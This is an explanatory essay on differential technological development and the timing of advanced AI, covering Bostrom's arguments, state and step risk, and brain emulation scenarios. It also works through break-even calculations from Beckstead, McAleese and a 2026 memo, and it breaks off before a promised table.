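# How to judge whether a technology's earlier arrival makes advanced AI safer

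## Why the order in which technologies arrive might matter

Differential technological development is a strategy that aims to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that defences arrive before the threats they address. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on dangers that could end human civilisation or permanently ruin its prospects. Recent interest centres on synthetic biology and artificial intelligence.

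An AI system's capabilities are what it is able to do, whatever its aims, and alignment is the work of making it pursue what its developers or users intend. People who fear that capabilities will advance faster than alignment often argue that some other technology should come sooner, such as tools for seeing inside AI models, machine-checked proofs that software behaves as specified, controls on computer chips, better defences against pandemics, or computer emulations of human brains. Each is a sequencing argument, which claims that the world is safer if technology A arrives before technology B, or earlier than it otherwise would. Such arguments are easy to make but hard to check, because we can observe only the order in which technologies actually arrived.

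### Bostrom's principle and the charge of futility

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom wrote that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development, because many independent powers exist and surveillance is limited. Bans are hardest to enforce when the work needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but it is nearly useless against a machine that copies itself in the natural environment, because a single violation could destroy humanity. Governments and funders can still change the speed of each line of research, and perhaps therefore the order in which technologies arrive. In nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defensive systems in place before many independent powers held offensive ones. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear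 and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the introductory post *Differential technological development* quotes at length, Bostrom argued that even if every technology arrives in the end, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and that funding can change all of these. He was answering the standard objection that trying to influence technological development is futile because somebody will build anything that can be built. He called the idea behind this objection the "technological completion conjecture": unless scientific and technological effort more or less ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He also noted that researchers use the futility argument to oppose funding cuts, but hardly ever to tell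 a government that it can save its money because foreign laboratories will do the same work anyway.

The historical record gives this reply some support. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* reviews several centuries of attempts to restrain technologies and finds no completely effective ban. Restraint worked best where the equipment was large, expensive and visible, where few people wanted the technology, or where a single authority made the decision. Sandberg also argues that order is often an accident, because many technologies develop slowly and independently. Nothing required vaccines to come after long-range sea voyages, and the opposite order could have spared the Americas their great epidemics. This thought experiment makes another order conceivable but doesn't identify anyone who could have brought it about. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen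 (2024) thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. He compares them to door locks, which people are right to fit even though they don't stop a determined burglar.

Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to hurry along included superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds in almost every field. He reasoned that it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous gap between the arrival of nanotechnological weapons and the defences against them. Nielsen suspects that few people today would class work on superintelligence as protective, and wonders how much such judgments depend on which danger is in the news. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, by 2014 Bostrom judged the danger of waiting to be low compared with the danger of the transition to advanced AI. His principle was the same as in 2002, but his estimates had changed enough to favour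 approaching superintelligence slowly.

### Kinds of technology

"Protective" covers several different relations between technologies, which is part of the trouble. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea into the academic literature on innovation policy and distinguished four categories. The examples below come mostly from Sandberg, a co-author.

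| Category | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Harms society, either insidiously or through a possible catastrophe | Experiments that make a dangerous virus spread more easily |
| Safety | Modifies a risky technology so that it does less harm | Carbon capture at a fossil-fuel power station |
| Defensive | Lowers the risk while leaving the risky technology as it is | A vaccine against a whole class of viruses |
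| Substitute | Offers similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of fossil fuels |

The boundaries between these categories are blurry. Sandberg classes seat belts and airbags as defensive technology because they leave the basic car unchanged, but an engineer might just as easily call them modifications of the car. Nielsen raises the more serious problem that informed people disagree about whether a technology protects at all. Many analysts of the American "Star Wars" programme argued that a missile shield would make a country more likely to strike first, because it would be safe from retaliation. A vaccine can help an attacker who has already immunised his own side. Bostrom has named some forms of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as something to avoid developing, while others see it as part of the defence against climate change. In such cases, whether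 a technology counts as defensive depends on who holds it and what they do with it, so nobody can tell from the design alone.

A safety technology can also be invented years before it protects anyone. In the 1960s the United States began to fit its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks meant to prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg reports that military resentment delayed their introduction for many years, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. If we judged the order in which technologies arrive by their invention dates, we would count years of safety that the locks did not provide.

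### State risk and step risk

Whether delay is good or bad depends on the type of risk. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, gives the example that if nobody can deflect asteroids, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. The world incurs step risk only once, when it goes through a particular transition. The length of the transition does not generally determine how dangerous it is, so there is no default case for or against postponing it.

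*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) uses the example of a patient with advanced heart disease. The patient has a small chance of dying on any given day, and this "state risk" accumulates the longer they wait for bypass surgery. The surgery carries a much larger "step risk", but only once, and that risk may shrink during the wait because a more skilful surgeon may become available. The best date for the operation depends on whether the state risk accumulates faster than the step risk shrinks.

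McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, put rough figures on the same trade-off for superintelligent AI. He guessed that such a system, built in 2022, would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, he put the state risks, including asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war and climate change, at about 0.003 percentage points a year. On these numbers, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. The one-point figure is a guess with no measurement behind it, but delay would still reduce total risk even if that figure were a hundred times too high.

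Including other step risks narrows the margin. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers, including unforeseen ones, add up to about 8 per cent over the century, not far below his 10 per cent for AI. Spread evenly, that is roughly 0.08 percentage points a year, which reduces the factor of 300 to about 12. A well-aligned superintelligence might help the world through those dangers too, which is the best reason for wanting it early. McAleese answers that rushing AI to get ahead of engineered pandemics also leaves less time for alignment research. Slowing the work that makes such pandemics possible would change the order without losing that time, if anyone could manage it.

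### What "earlier" and "slower" can mean

Someone who wants AI to go slower may care about whether it arrives before or after another technology, how gradually it develops, or how far away it is from today. Any one of these can easily change without the others changing.

Suppose that machines for printing DNA on a laboratory bench are safe to sell once good software exists to screen requests for dangerous sequences. On this argument, the software must come first, but it makes no difference whether the printers arrive in five years or fifty. A funder who speeds up both by a year therefore gains nothing.

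*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives a formal reason to prefer gradual scaling, meaning small jumps rather than large ones, because a society that scales a technology up slowly can learn how dangerous it is before much is at stake, and gains time to write rules or develop remedies. In an extension of the paper's model, a harmful technology becomes harmless at a rate λ(*l*, *t*), where *l* is the scale of use and *t* is time. The rate never rises as *l* grows and may fall, reflecting the assumption that harms are harder to repair at large scale. The benefit comes from staying small while learning, so a late start followed by a sudden leap would lose it.

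Distance from today is the number of years left before a technology arrives. Extra years leave more time for things that are improving anyway, such as laws and international institutions, and for research that nobody has planned yet. This protection is vaguer than what a good order provides, but it does not depend on one particular defence arriving in time.

Delaying advanced AI can also make its arrival more sudden. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause in AI development, progress may be explosive when the pause ends, and Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. For many settings of his model, he recommends moving quickly until a highly capable system exists, then waiting some months or a few years before full deployment. He assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the real system to study, so waiting is most useful at that point. The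 paper considers only the interests of people now alive, for whom each year of delay means many deaths from disease and old age. A reader who also cares about future generations may reject the recommended dates but still distinguish between when a system becomes possible and when anyone should launch it.

### How one technology moves another

Several further terms describe what happens when somebody tries to move a single technology and others shift along with it.

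Technology coupling means that progress towards one technology reliably leads to another. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom's main example is that attempts to emulate a human brain may yield "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying any person.

A spillover is an effect of research outside its intended purpose. For AI, the most important kind is safety research that speeds up capabilities. Even people whose job is to look for spillovers can miss them. Sandberg recounts that Soviet military censors in the 1960s let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no reason to keep it secret. American engineers translated it and used it for their stealth bomber. We can't tell from one case how often this happens.

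Counterfactual speed-up is how much sooner an action makes something happen. If a grant pays for a result that another laboratory would have published six months later, the speed-up is six months, however good the work. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each produced a speed-up of a decade or more, but both used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race, so they are poor guides to what an ordinary funder can do.

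The safety tax is the extra cost or delay of building an AI system safely. It matters because developers compete. McAleese observes that a developer of safe superintelligence must both build it and align it, while a careless rival only has to build it. If a safety method lowers the safety tax, more developers may be willing to use it.

Hardware overhang is existing computing power that a new AI method could use immediately, which would make the jump in capability more abrupt. McAleese adds that cheap and plentiful hardware lets more organisations, including small ones that can't afford a safety team, build dangerous systems. Bostrom judged faster hardware progress to be harmful on balance, partly for such reasons.

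### Three quantities to estimate

Any sequencing argument needs estimates of how far the proposed action shifts the technology's arrival, what else it shifts, and how those shifts change the probability of a good outcome. Suppose an action brings a protective technology forward by *a* months and also brings dangerous capabilities forward by *b* months. If each month of *a* raises the probability of a good outcome by *g*, and each month of *b* lowers it by *h*, the action helps when *ag* is greater than *bh* and breaks even when *b* = *ag*/*h*.

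Suppose a research programme delivers a safety method twelve months early, and that each of those months lowers risk by 0.1 percentage points, while each month by which dangerous AI arrives earlier raises it by 0.3. The programme then reduces risk overall if it speeds up dangerous AI by less than four months. In real cases, the months seldom have equal effects. In the DNA printer example, all the benefit comes from the one month that puts screening ahead of printing.

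Sandbrink and colleagues' approach depends on being able to predict what a technology will do and to change its relative timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. According to Sandberg, prediction works best when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, as with the destructive power of nuclear weapons, or when the technology improves incrementally or is adopted slowly. He expects it to work worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are many and mixed. AI is one of these, so *b* is likely to be the hardest of the four numbers to estimate in advance.

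## Comparing possible orders of arrival: the example of brain emulation

In scenario decomposition, an analyst tests a sequencing argument by listing the possible orders of arrival, then estimating how likely each order is and how likely it is to lead to a good outcome. The most developed example concerns whole brain emulation, a proposed technology for running a working copy of a person's brain on a computer. Some people who worry about advanced AI would like emulation to come first, because a copied human would start out with human values. Others expect that emulation research will fall short of a copy and that AI developers will instead use it to learn the brain's methods.

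### Three routes to human-level AI

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) compares three routes to a machine at least as capable as people in most kinds of thinking. For whole brain emulation, researchers scan a particular person's brain, turn the scan into a model and run it. For neuromorphic AI, they borrow only some key features of the brain's design. For AI built from scratch, programmers devise the algorithms themselves. Today's language models count as built from scratch because, although artificial neural networks took their founding idea from biology, most of the advances since have come from engineering and mathematics.

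Emulating a brain requires both a map of that particular brain and the rules by which its cells work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on AI safety strategy, calls making the map scanning and working out the rules "functionalization". A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion connections between them. Scientists finished mapping the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024 but have not yet done the same for a mouse. According to the memo, the most advanced simulation of a whole animal in 2026 is of a tiny worm, and the simulated worm can move but cannot learn.

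### Bostrom's analysis

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom examined three supposed benefits of emulation and found reasons to doubt each of them, as *Superintelligence 27* recounts.

Supporters hope that emulations will be predictable, because people have long experience of what humans can do and how they fail. Bostrom answered that this experience is a poor guide to modified emulations, and that engineers can design an AI to be easy to understand.

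Supporters also expect emulations to inherit human values. But an emulation good enough to do paid work may be too crude to preserve the original person's conscience, so a developer could have a product to sell before its emulations are accurate enough to be safe. Humans are also often unkind, and Bostrom was not sure that human nature is a desirable template.

The remaining possible benefit is a slower take-off, a more gradual rise from human-level ability to something far beyond it. Take-off might be slower because emulations need so much computing power that little hardware overhang exists when they arrive, or because they are faster and more numerous than people without being better thinkers. A slow take-off would leave more time to keep control, but it would also make several rival powers more likely to share the lead, which Bostrom thought bad.

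He was not sure that emulation would be slower at all, and a simulation from the same year supports that doubt. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated 100,000 possible futures and recorded which ingredient arrived last: computing power in 56 per cent, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. If computing power comes last, emulations are scarce and expensive at first, and emulated animals give years of warning. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough may come when there are already enough computers to run huge numbers of emulations at once. When Sandberg used a different set of historical data on computing costs, neuroscience came last in 51 per cent of the futures that reached emulation. So the choice between two reasonable data sets changes which kind of take-off looks more likely.

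Bostrom expected AI built from scratch to become more powerful than any emulation, so even if emulations arrived safely, the world would still face a second transition, from emulation to AI. If AI came first, there would be only one transition. But he thought the later transition might go better with emulations around. They would already be fast and numerous, which would narrow the gap between a new AI and whoever had to control it. The group that led in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without rivals rushing it. He concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but he could not say whether it lowers the total risk.

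Technology coupling counted against promoting emulation, because work on emulation could also lead to neuromorphic AI, which Bostrom ranked as the least safe of the three. Neuromorphic AI would be hard to align because it would be as messy as a brain, and it would lack the compassion that a faithful copy of a decent person would have.

He did not reject emulation outright. Promoting it looks better to someone who doubts that humans can solve the problem of controlling AI without help, and who worries less about neuromorphic AI, a second transition or shared power. It also looks better if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, because a modest push will not change which comes first if one is decades ahead of the other.

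### Eth's J-shaped curve

Eth agrees that neuromorphic AI is the worst of the three, and that the later shift to AI built from scratch would be more dangerous than the arrival of emulation. He still prefers that emulation come first, mainly because he thinks emulations would help the world through that shift.

He draws the comparison as a graph, with similarity to the human brain on the horizontal axis and expected safety on the vertical axis. As a design becomes more brain-like, it becomes messier and harder to align with any chosen values, so safety falls. Close to a complete copy, the machine begins to carry over human values from the brain, and safety rises steeply. The curve looks like a letter J, with AI built from scratch at the short left-hand end, neuromorphic AI in the dip, and emulation at the top of the long arm. The curve is based on argument rather than data, so nobody knows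 how accurate a copy must be before safety starts to rise, and a slightly inaccurate copy could still be in the dip.

Several of Eth's reasons concern the arrival of emulations. Brains tolerate small disturbances, so minor errors in a copy may do little harm. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about detecting antisocial people. Billions of human-level minds exist today and none has taken over the world, so one more should not be able to do so immediately. The brain's tangled design would also make it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly, which would give people time to stop a dangerous one.

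His other reasons concern the second transition. Emulations of clever and ethical people could work on alignment much faster than their originals. They could also give far more examples and feedback to an AI that learns human values by observation. Eth expects public debate to favour ethical candidates for copying. He concedes that markets might choose differently, citing *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's 2016 forecast of a society run by emulations. Hanson expects employers to copy the most profitable workers, who would be patient and careful by today's standards. But they would live in a fiercely competitive economy, where firms might consider safeguards on AI dispensable.

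Eth favours a push for emulation only if it does not raise the chance that neuromorphic AI arrives first. He therefore looks for a technology that helps emulation more than it helps neuromorphic AI, and proposes nanoscale neural probes, which would be small enough to record what happens within and between individual cells in a living brain.

Eth argues that emulation probably requires nanoscale neural probes. Much of the brain's information processing happens at a scale smaller than a cell, in the branches of neurons and the junctions between them, and it involves some 200 less common signalling chemicals in addition to the familiar ones. Electron microscopes can show this detail only in dead tissue, and hospital scanners work on living brains but their images are too coarse. A neuromorphic designer can substitute a different algorithm for whatever the instruments miss.

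Probes would also speed up neuroscience, which neuromorphic AI depends on. Eth replies with an argument about close races. Suppose neuromorphic AI would arrive one year before emulation without probes. Suppose also that probes let emulation gain two years on neuromorphic AI, and neuromorphic AI gain two years on AI built from scratch. If AI built from scratch would have arrived ten years after neuromorphic AI, emulation now comes first. If it would have arrived ten years before, it still comes first. The probes don't put neuromorphic AI first in either case.

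These gaps are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If neuromorphic AI were one year behind AI built from scratch and three years ahead of emulation, the same probes would make neuromorphic AI arrive first. It is also uncertain whether emulation needs the probes. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that researchers could instead combine scans of sliced brains with experiments on cells in a dish. Eth doubts that this would capture enough detail. The 2026 memo confirms part of his worry, since today's most detailed scanning methods destroy the tissue and cannot track how connections change over days. Its author still expects laboratory-grown neurons or molecular simulations to provide the missing information.

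### Adding up the scenarios

The formula behind scenario decomposition is a weighted average. Let *pᵢ* be the chance that order *i* occurs, and *gᵢ* the chance of a good outcome if it does. The orders must not overlap and must cover every possibility, so that the *p*'s add up to 1. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

*G* = *p₁g₁* + *p₂g₂* + … + *pₙgₙ*

An action such as funding brain research can change both sets of numbers. If the new values are *pᵢ′* and *gᵢ′*, the change in *G* is

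Δ*G* = Σ(*pᵢ′* − *pᵢ*)*gᵢ* + Σ*pᵢ′*(*gᵢ′* − *gᵢ*)

The sum on the left is the effect of changing which order occurs, and the sum on the right is the effect of making each order safer or more dangerous, for instance by leaving less time to prepare.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The push shifts ten percentage points away from AI built from scratch, five to emulation and five to neuromorphic AI.

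| What arrives first | Chance of a good outcome (*g*) | Chance of this order before the push (*p*) | Chance of this order after the push (*p′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| AI built from scratch | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Neuromorphic AI | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Overall chance of a good outcome (*G*) | | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The push doubles the chance that emulation comes first but does not change *G*, which is 0.035 + 0.400 + 0.045 = 0.48 before the push and 0.07 + 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.48 afterwards.

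Call the leak *L* the number of points that go to neuromorphic AI for each point that goes to emulation. A point moved to emulation gains 0.7 − 0.5, and a point moved to neuromorphic AI loses 0.5 − 0.3. The break-even leak is therefore

*L* = (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 1

The push helps if the probability that neuromorphic AI arrives first rises by less than one point for every point emulation gains. This threshold is sensitive to the *g*'s. If emulation is worth only 0.55, the threshold falls to 0.25 points. Eth's condition that neuromorphic AI should become no likelier to arrive first is stricter than necessary, since it allows no rise at all.

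The calculation so far assumes that the push does not change the *g*'s. Suppose it also brings all advanced AI slightly closer, so that people have less time to prepare and every *g* falls by 0.01. *G* then drops from 0.48 to 0.47, and the push is harmful. Even with no leak, moving five points to emulation would gain only 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which just cancels the loss. A small loss of preparation time matters so much because it lowers *G* whichever technology comes first, while the benefit comes only in the few cases where the push changes the order.

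The same notation shows where Bostrom and Eth disagree. The *g* for emulation is *s* × *t*, where *s* is the chance that emulations arrive safely and *t* is the chance that the later transition to AI goes well with their help. Emulation first is better than AI built from scratch when *st* is greater than 0.5. If *s* is 0.9, *t* must be above about 0.56. Emulations would then have to improve the odds of the AI transition by about six percentage points to make up for the danger of their own arrival. Eth is confident that they would help enough, and Bostrom was not.

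People's estimates of the *p*'s differ at least as much. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey in which Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Whole brain emulation got 0 per cent among the hundred most cited authors in AI and 46 per cent among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence. Respondents could choose several approaches, so these are not probabilities of arriving first, but they suggest that an analyst's *p* for emulation could depend heavily on whom they ask. Sandberg's simulation gave even odds of emulation by 2064, if it ever arrives, and 2.4 per cent by 2040. With the alternative data on computing costs, the 2040 figure rose to 10 per cent. Sandberg described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses.

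### Partial emulations on the way to a whole one

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues in effect that the leak is far above break-even. It accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful and perhaps worth the risks. But it argues that while solving nearly all of the problem would be great, solving between 5 and 95 per cent of it would be quite bad, and that a research programme that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that middle range.

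The argument starts from the premise that some of the brain's parts and processes are much easier to reach, record and model than others, so scientists will understand those much sooner. The early successes will be partial emulations, the author's term for anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count, even though it could neither speak nor think.

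Partial emulations are likely to reproduce human abilities before human character, because it is easier to check whether a program solves problems than whether it cares about the right things. Researchers who lack data on some brain process may fill the gap with machine learning and train the model until it performs well, which makes it more capable but not more human. The result might behave like a person for thirty seconds and then drift, because its artificial way of learning changes it in ways a human mind would not change. Meanwhile, AI companies could adopt any pieces that work, and they are better equipped than neuroscientists to turn them into products.

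Investors are already paying for AI modelled on the brain. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company, valued at $2.5 billion, that wants to build brain-inspired models that use much less power than large language models. The investment shows that there would be demand for partial results from emulation research, but not that the research has produced any commercially valuable results yet.

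The essay also considers three ways to avoid the leak. A single project could keep its results secret, but the author doubts that anyone could do this for such large and lengthy work. Researchers could instead try to copy the brain without understanding it, but they would still need small test models, and tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. Or they could leave out the slow chemical changes that underlie learning and reproduce only fast electrical signals. That would yield a person who lasts perhaps a minute, and the author considers such a person about as useful as an existing language model.

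In the comments below the essay, one reader argued that leaks hardly matter because AI companies are improving their systems without help from neuroscience. Without a ban on AI research, the reader said, these companies will reach superintelligence anyway, and under a ban they could not use what leaked. The author answered that emulation is supposed to be decisive because it can do something AI cannot, and developers would obtain that ability from partial results before a whole emulation existed. The author added that emulation research during a ban would produce new AI algorithms, making the ban harder to sustain. The point about new abilities counts against wanting emulations for their superior intelligence, but has less force against wanting them only for their human values.

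The author does not estimate *L*. Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI, which could mean that leaks are rare, but the author thinks it means only that neuroscience has not yet advanced far enough to offer much worth using. Either explanation would account for the small contribution so far, so the historical evidence does not show which is right.

### Byrnes's exception for connectomics

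Connectomics is the mapping of which neurons connect to which. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2023 that faster progress in it would make advanced AI safer, even if most research towards emulation would not.

Byrnes bases his case on a theory of how the brain divides its work. The cortex and some other regions run large, fairly uniform learning algorithms, which he regards as the source of human intelligence. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate drives, including hunger, the aversion to pain and the social instincts that he thinks give rise to morality. He wants scientists to understand the drives well before the learning algorithms, because otherwise somebody will know how to build a brain-like AI without knowing how to make it compassionate. He complains that most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms work on the learning regions, which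 are also easier to understand.

A wiring map would mainly help researchers understand the drives. In the cortex, it would record what an animal has learned, much as a file of trained parameters records what an AI model has learned, but would show little about how the animal learned it. Because the cortex is fairly uniform, scientists have already learned from small samples much of what a full map could show. The regions that hold the drives, by contrast, are a tangle of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Byrnes reckons that researchers characterise about ten more groups each year, so covering them all at that pace would take centuries. A map would show which ones to study first. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, make a similar case to policymakers, noting that existing maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour.

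In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes agreed with the essay's main point about projects that aim at a true human emulation, but defended connectomics. The essay's author was unpersuaded, because people have often promised to help alignment a lot while speeding up capabilities only slightly, and the results have been bad. The author wrote that a used-car lot probably contains a good car, but a buyer who cannot tell which one it is should shop elsewhere. Byrnes called this an overreaction, like ignoring every warning of catastrophe because earlier ones proved false. He thinks people have to examine the mechanism in each case.

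They also value delay differently. The author thinks alignment research seems unlikely to succeed soon, and so would give up much of it for a longer delay. Byrnes doubts that any delay can last, so he would accept a small chance of speeding up AI to gain knowledge that alignment will need. Two people could therefore agree on how much a project would speed up AI and still disagree about whether to fund it.

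Byrnes has the advantage of naming a mechanism that scientists can check. If a detailed map of a piece of cortex revealed how it learns, his case would be much weaker. Timing is also a problem for brain mapping. In 2023 Byrnes thought it was not crazy to hope for a complete map of a human brain in the 2030s, but in the 2026 exchange he spoke of 2040, 2050 or later. Jain and Lichtman (2026), who work on such maps, expect AI to drive much of the remaining progress. To the extent that brain maps depend on better AI, they will arrive too late to help people prepare for it.

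### Whether emulation could come in time to matter

The worked example gave emulation a 5 per cent chance of coming first, which may be too high. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation might cost about a billion dollars in the 2030s, and the first human emulation tens of billions by the late 2040s. These estimates depend on earlier success with a brain of under a million neurons, and he says the human date could slip by another 20 to 50 years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, which leaves almost no overlap with the timeline for emulation.

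Emulation could still follow soon after AI. Very capable AI could enormously speed up the analysis, but not the biological work. Laboratory-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, brain tissue needs weeks of chemical preparation, and a sensible team would test the whole process on a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it. The memo's estimate is a minimum of about six months if nearly everything goes right, and more realistically over a year.

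It also casts doubt on how useful the first emulations would be. Each might need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, cost about $40,000 an hour and run at up to five times human speed. An hour of its work would then cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a well-paid professional's. Eth had relied on Hanson's estimate that emulations might think about 1,000 times faster than people. Cheaper chips would lower the price, but raising the speed would be harder, because thousands of chips must exchange signals at every step of the simulation. If emulations ran at closer to five times human speed than 1,000 times, they would help much less in the second transition than Eth supposed.

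An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might also behave like the original person on an unfamiliar drug. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how they think. Eth's view that minor errors are tolerable may hold for how the brain behaves from second to second, but it looks doubtful for how a personality develops over months.

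The memo estimates the cost-effectiveness of spending $100 million before human-level AI exists. The estimate covers only the one kind of world in which the memo's author thinks emulation could matter, where governments have halted further AI development and emulations become available before the halt breaks down.

It begins with a counterfactual speed-up of 0.3 months, or about nine days. Those days make a difference only if the moratorium would have collapsed during them. If it has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month and emulations take *T* months to build, the probability that a gain of Δ months makes the difference is roughly

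*h*Δe^(−*hT*)

This is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, because a very fragile moratorium collapses before emulations are ready with or without the delay, and a very solid one outlasts the delay. If *T* is 12 months, the maximum is 0.3/(12e), or about 0.9 per cent. The author lowers this to 0.3 per cent because the moratorium is unlikely to be exactly that fragile.

The remaining inputs are a 10 per cent chance that emulations are useful in principle, a 10 per cent chance that the world can then sustain a moratorium, and a ten-point reduction in existential risk if emulations arrive in time. Multiplied together, these give

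0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

So spending $100 million would lower existential risk by about three in a million. The author concludes that investing $10 million might be worthwhile, but that $1 billion looks like poor value.

Each input is a guess, and raising both of the 10 per cent probabilities to 30 would multiply the answer by nine. The estimate also leaves out the leak. An appendix, written mostly by the AI model Claude, calculates that the same $100 million would bring advanced AI forward by about a day, which the memo treats as negligible. A day is small compared with the years of AI development ahead, but if each year of alignment research lowers risk by one percentage point, as McAleese guesses, losing a day adds about 27 in a million to the risk, nine times the benefit. The investment would reduce risk overall only if that guess were more than about nine times too high.

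### Brittle chains and missing scenarios

*Superintelligence 27* warns that the many detailed lines of reasoning in Bostrom's chapter may be brittle. An argument that needs ten independent claims to be true, each 90 per cent likely, has only a 35 per cent chance of being right. Even a short argument is fragile when its conclusion depends on the difference between two guesses. In the worked example, emulation scores 0.7 and AI built from scratch scores 0.5. Overrating emulation by 0.1 and underrating AI built from scratch by 0.1 would account for the entire gap, and nobody can estimate such quantities to within 0.1.

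Leaving out a scenario can distort the comparison more than getting a number wrong. The example treats "emulation first" as a single order, but some of those worlds would contain a faithful copy and others a capable mind with distorted values. Byrnes describes how scientists might reproduce the cortex before they understand the drives, and so get an emulation as clever as the original person but without what made that person safe. Suppose that a faithful copy has a *g* of 0.7 and a distorted one 0.2, and that two in five are distorted. The true *g* for emulation is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as for AI built from scratch. The break-even leak falls from one to zero, so a push that looked beneficial at a leak of one half turns out to be harmful.

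Omitting a scenario can also hide a benefit. Bostrom and Eth compared worlds by what arrives first. That comparison leaves out the memo's moratorium, in which AI comes first and emulation is still useful afterwards. An analyst who used only their categories would therefore count emulation research as worthless whenever AI comes first.

The list of outcomes can be incomplete as well. The memo sets aside whether emulations would have moral status, so it doesn't count any harm done to them. A reader of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objected that enhanced emulations would be vastly more powerful than everyone else, and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well. Anyone who accepts this objection has to assign a lower *g* to even a perfectly faithful emulation, and therefore accept less leakage from a push for emulation.

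## Numerical estimates of the risk added or removed by earlier arrival

Choosing between brain emulation and other routes to AI doesn't settle whether advanced AI of any kind should arrive sooner. Speeding it up leaves less time to prepare but lets AI help sooner against other dangers. Researchers who have quantified this trade-off since 2015 disagree about whether speeding up AI raises or lowers the total risk.

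### Beckstead's break-even calculation

In 2015 Nick Beckstead, a researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a small model in *Differential technological development* (not the introductory post of the same name). He took his inputs from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, reported in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). The median estimates were a 19 per cent chance of human extinction before 2100 and a 5 per cent chance of extinction through superintelligent AI. Beckstead treated the difference, 14 percentage points, as the risk from everything else.

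He assumed that these 14 points fall evenly on the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, and that the other risks shrink to almost nothing once somebody has built advanced AI safely. Each year by which AI arrives earlier then removes

14 / 85 ≈ 0.165 percentage points

of other risk. AI risk starts at 5 points, so a one-year speed-up breaks even if it raises AI risk by

0.165 / 5 ≈ 3.29 per cent of its value,

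or from 5 per cent to about 5.165 per cent. For a five-year speed-up the break-even rise is 16.47 per cent, and for ten years it is 32.94 per cent.

The model contains no estimate of how much a lost year of preparation raises AI risk, because Beckstead could think of no simple and reasonable way to make one. As an example, he instead supposed that 20 more years of safety research would halve AI risk from 5 to 2.5 per cent, an average reduction of 0.125 percentage points per year. A one-year speed-up would then add 0.125 points of AI risk and remove 0.165 points of other risk, reducing total risk by 0.04 points.

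Small changes to the example reverse the result. If 15 years of research were enough to halve the risk, each year of research would lower it by 0.167 points, and the speed-up would do slightly more harm than good. The result also reverses if research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year, halving it every 20 years. Losing one year then raises AI risk by 3.5 per cent, or 0.176 points, which is also above break-even.

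### When AI is the larger risk

Let *A* be the risk from AI, *O* the risk from everything else, and *f* the fraction by which one lost year raises AI risk. A one-year speed-up lowers total risk only if *O*/85 is greater than *fA*, so the break-even value is

*f* = *O*/(85*A*)

Beckstead tabulated this for several ratios of AI risk to other risk. The right-hand column below uses his preparation example, in which a lost year adds 2.5 per cent to AI risk.

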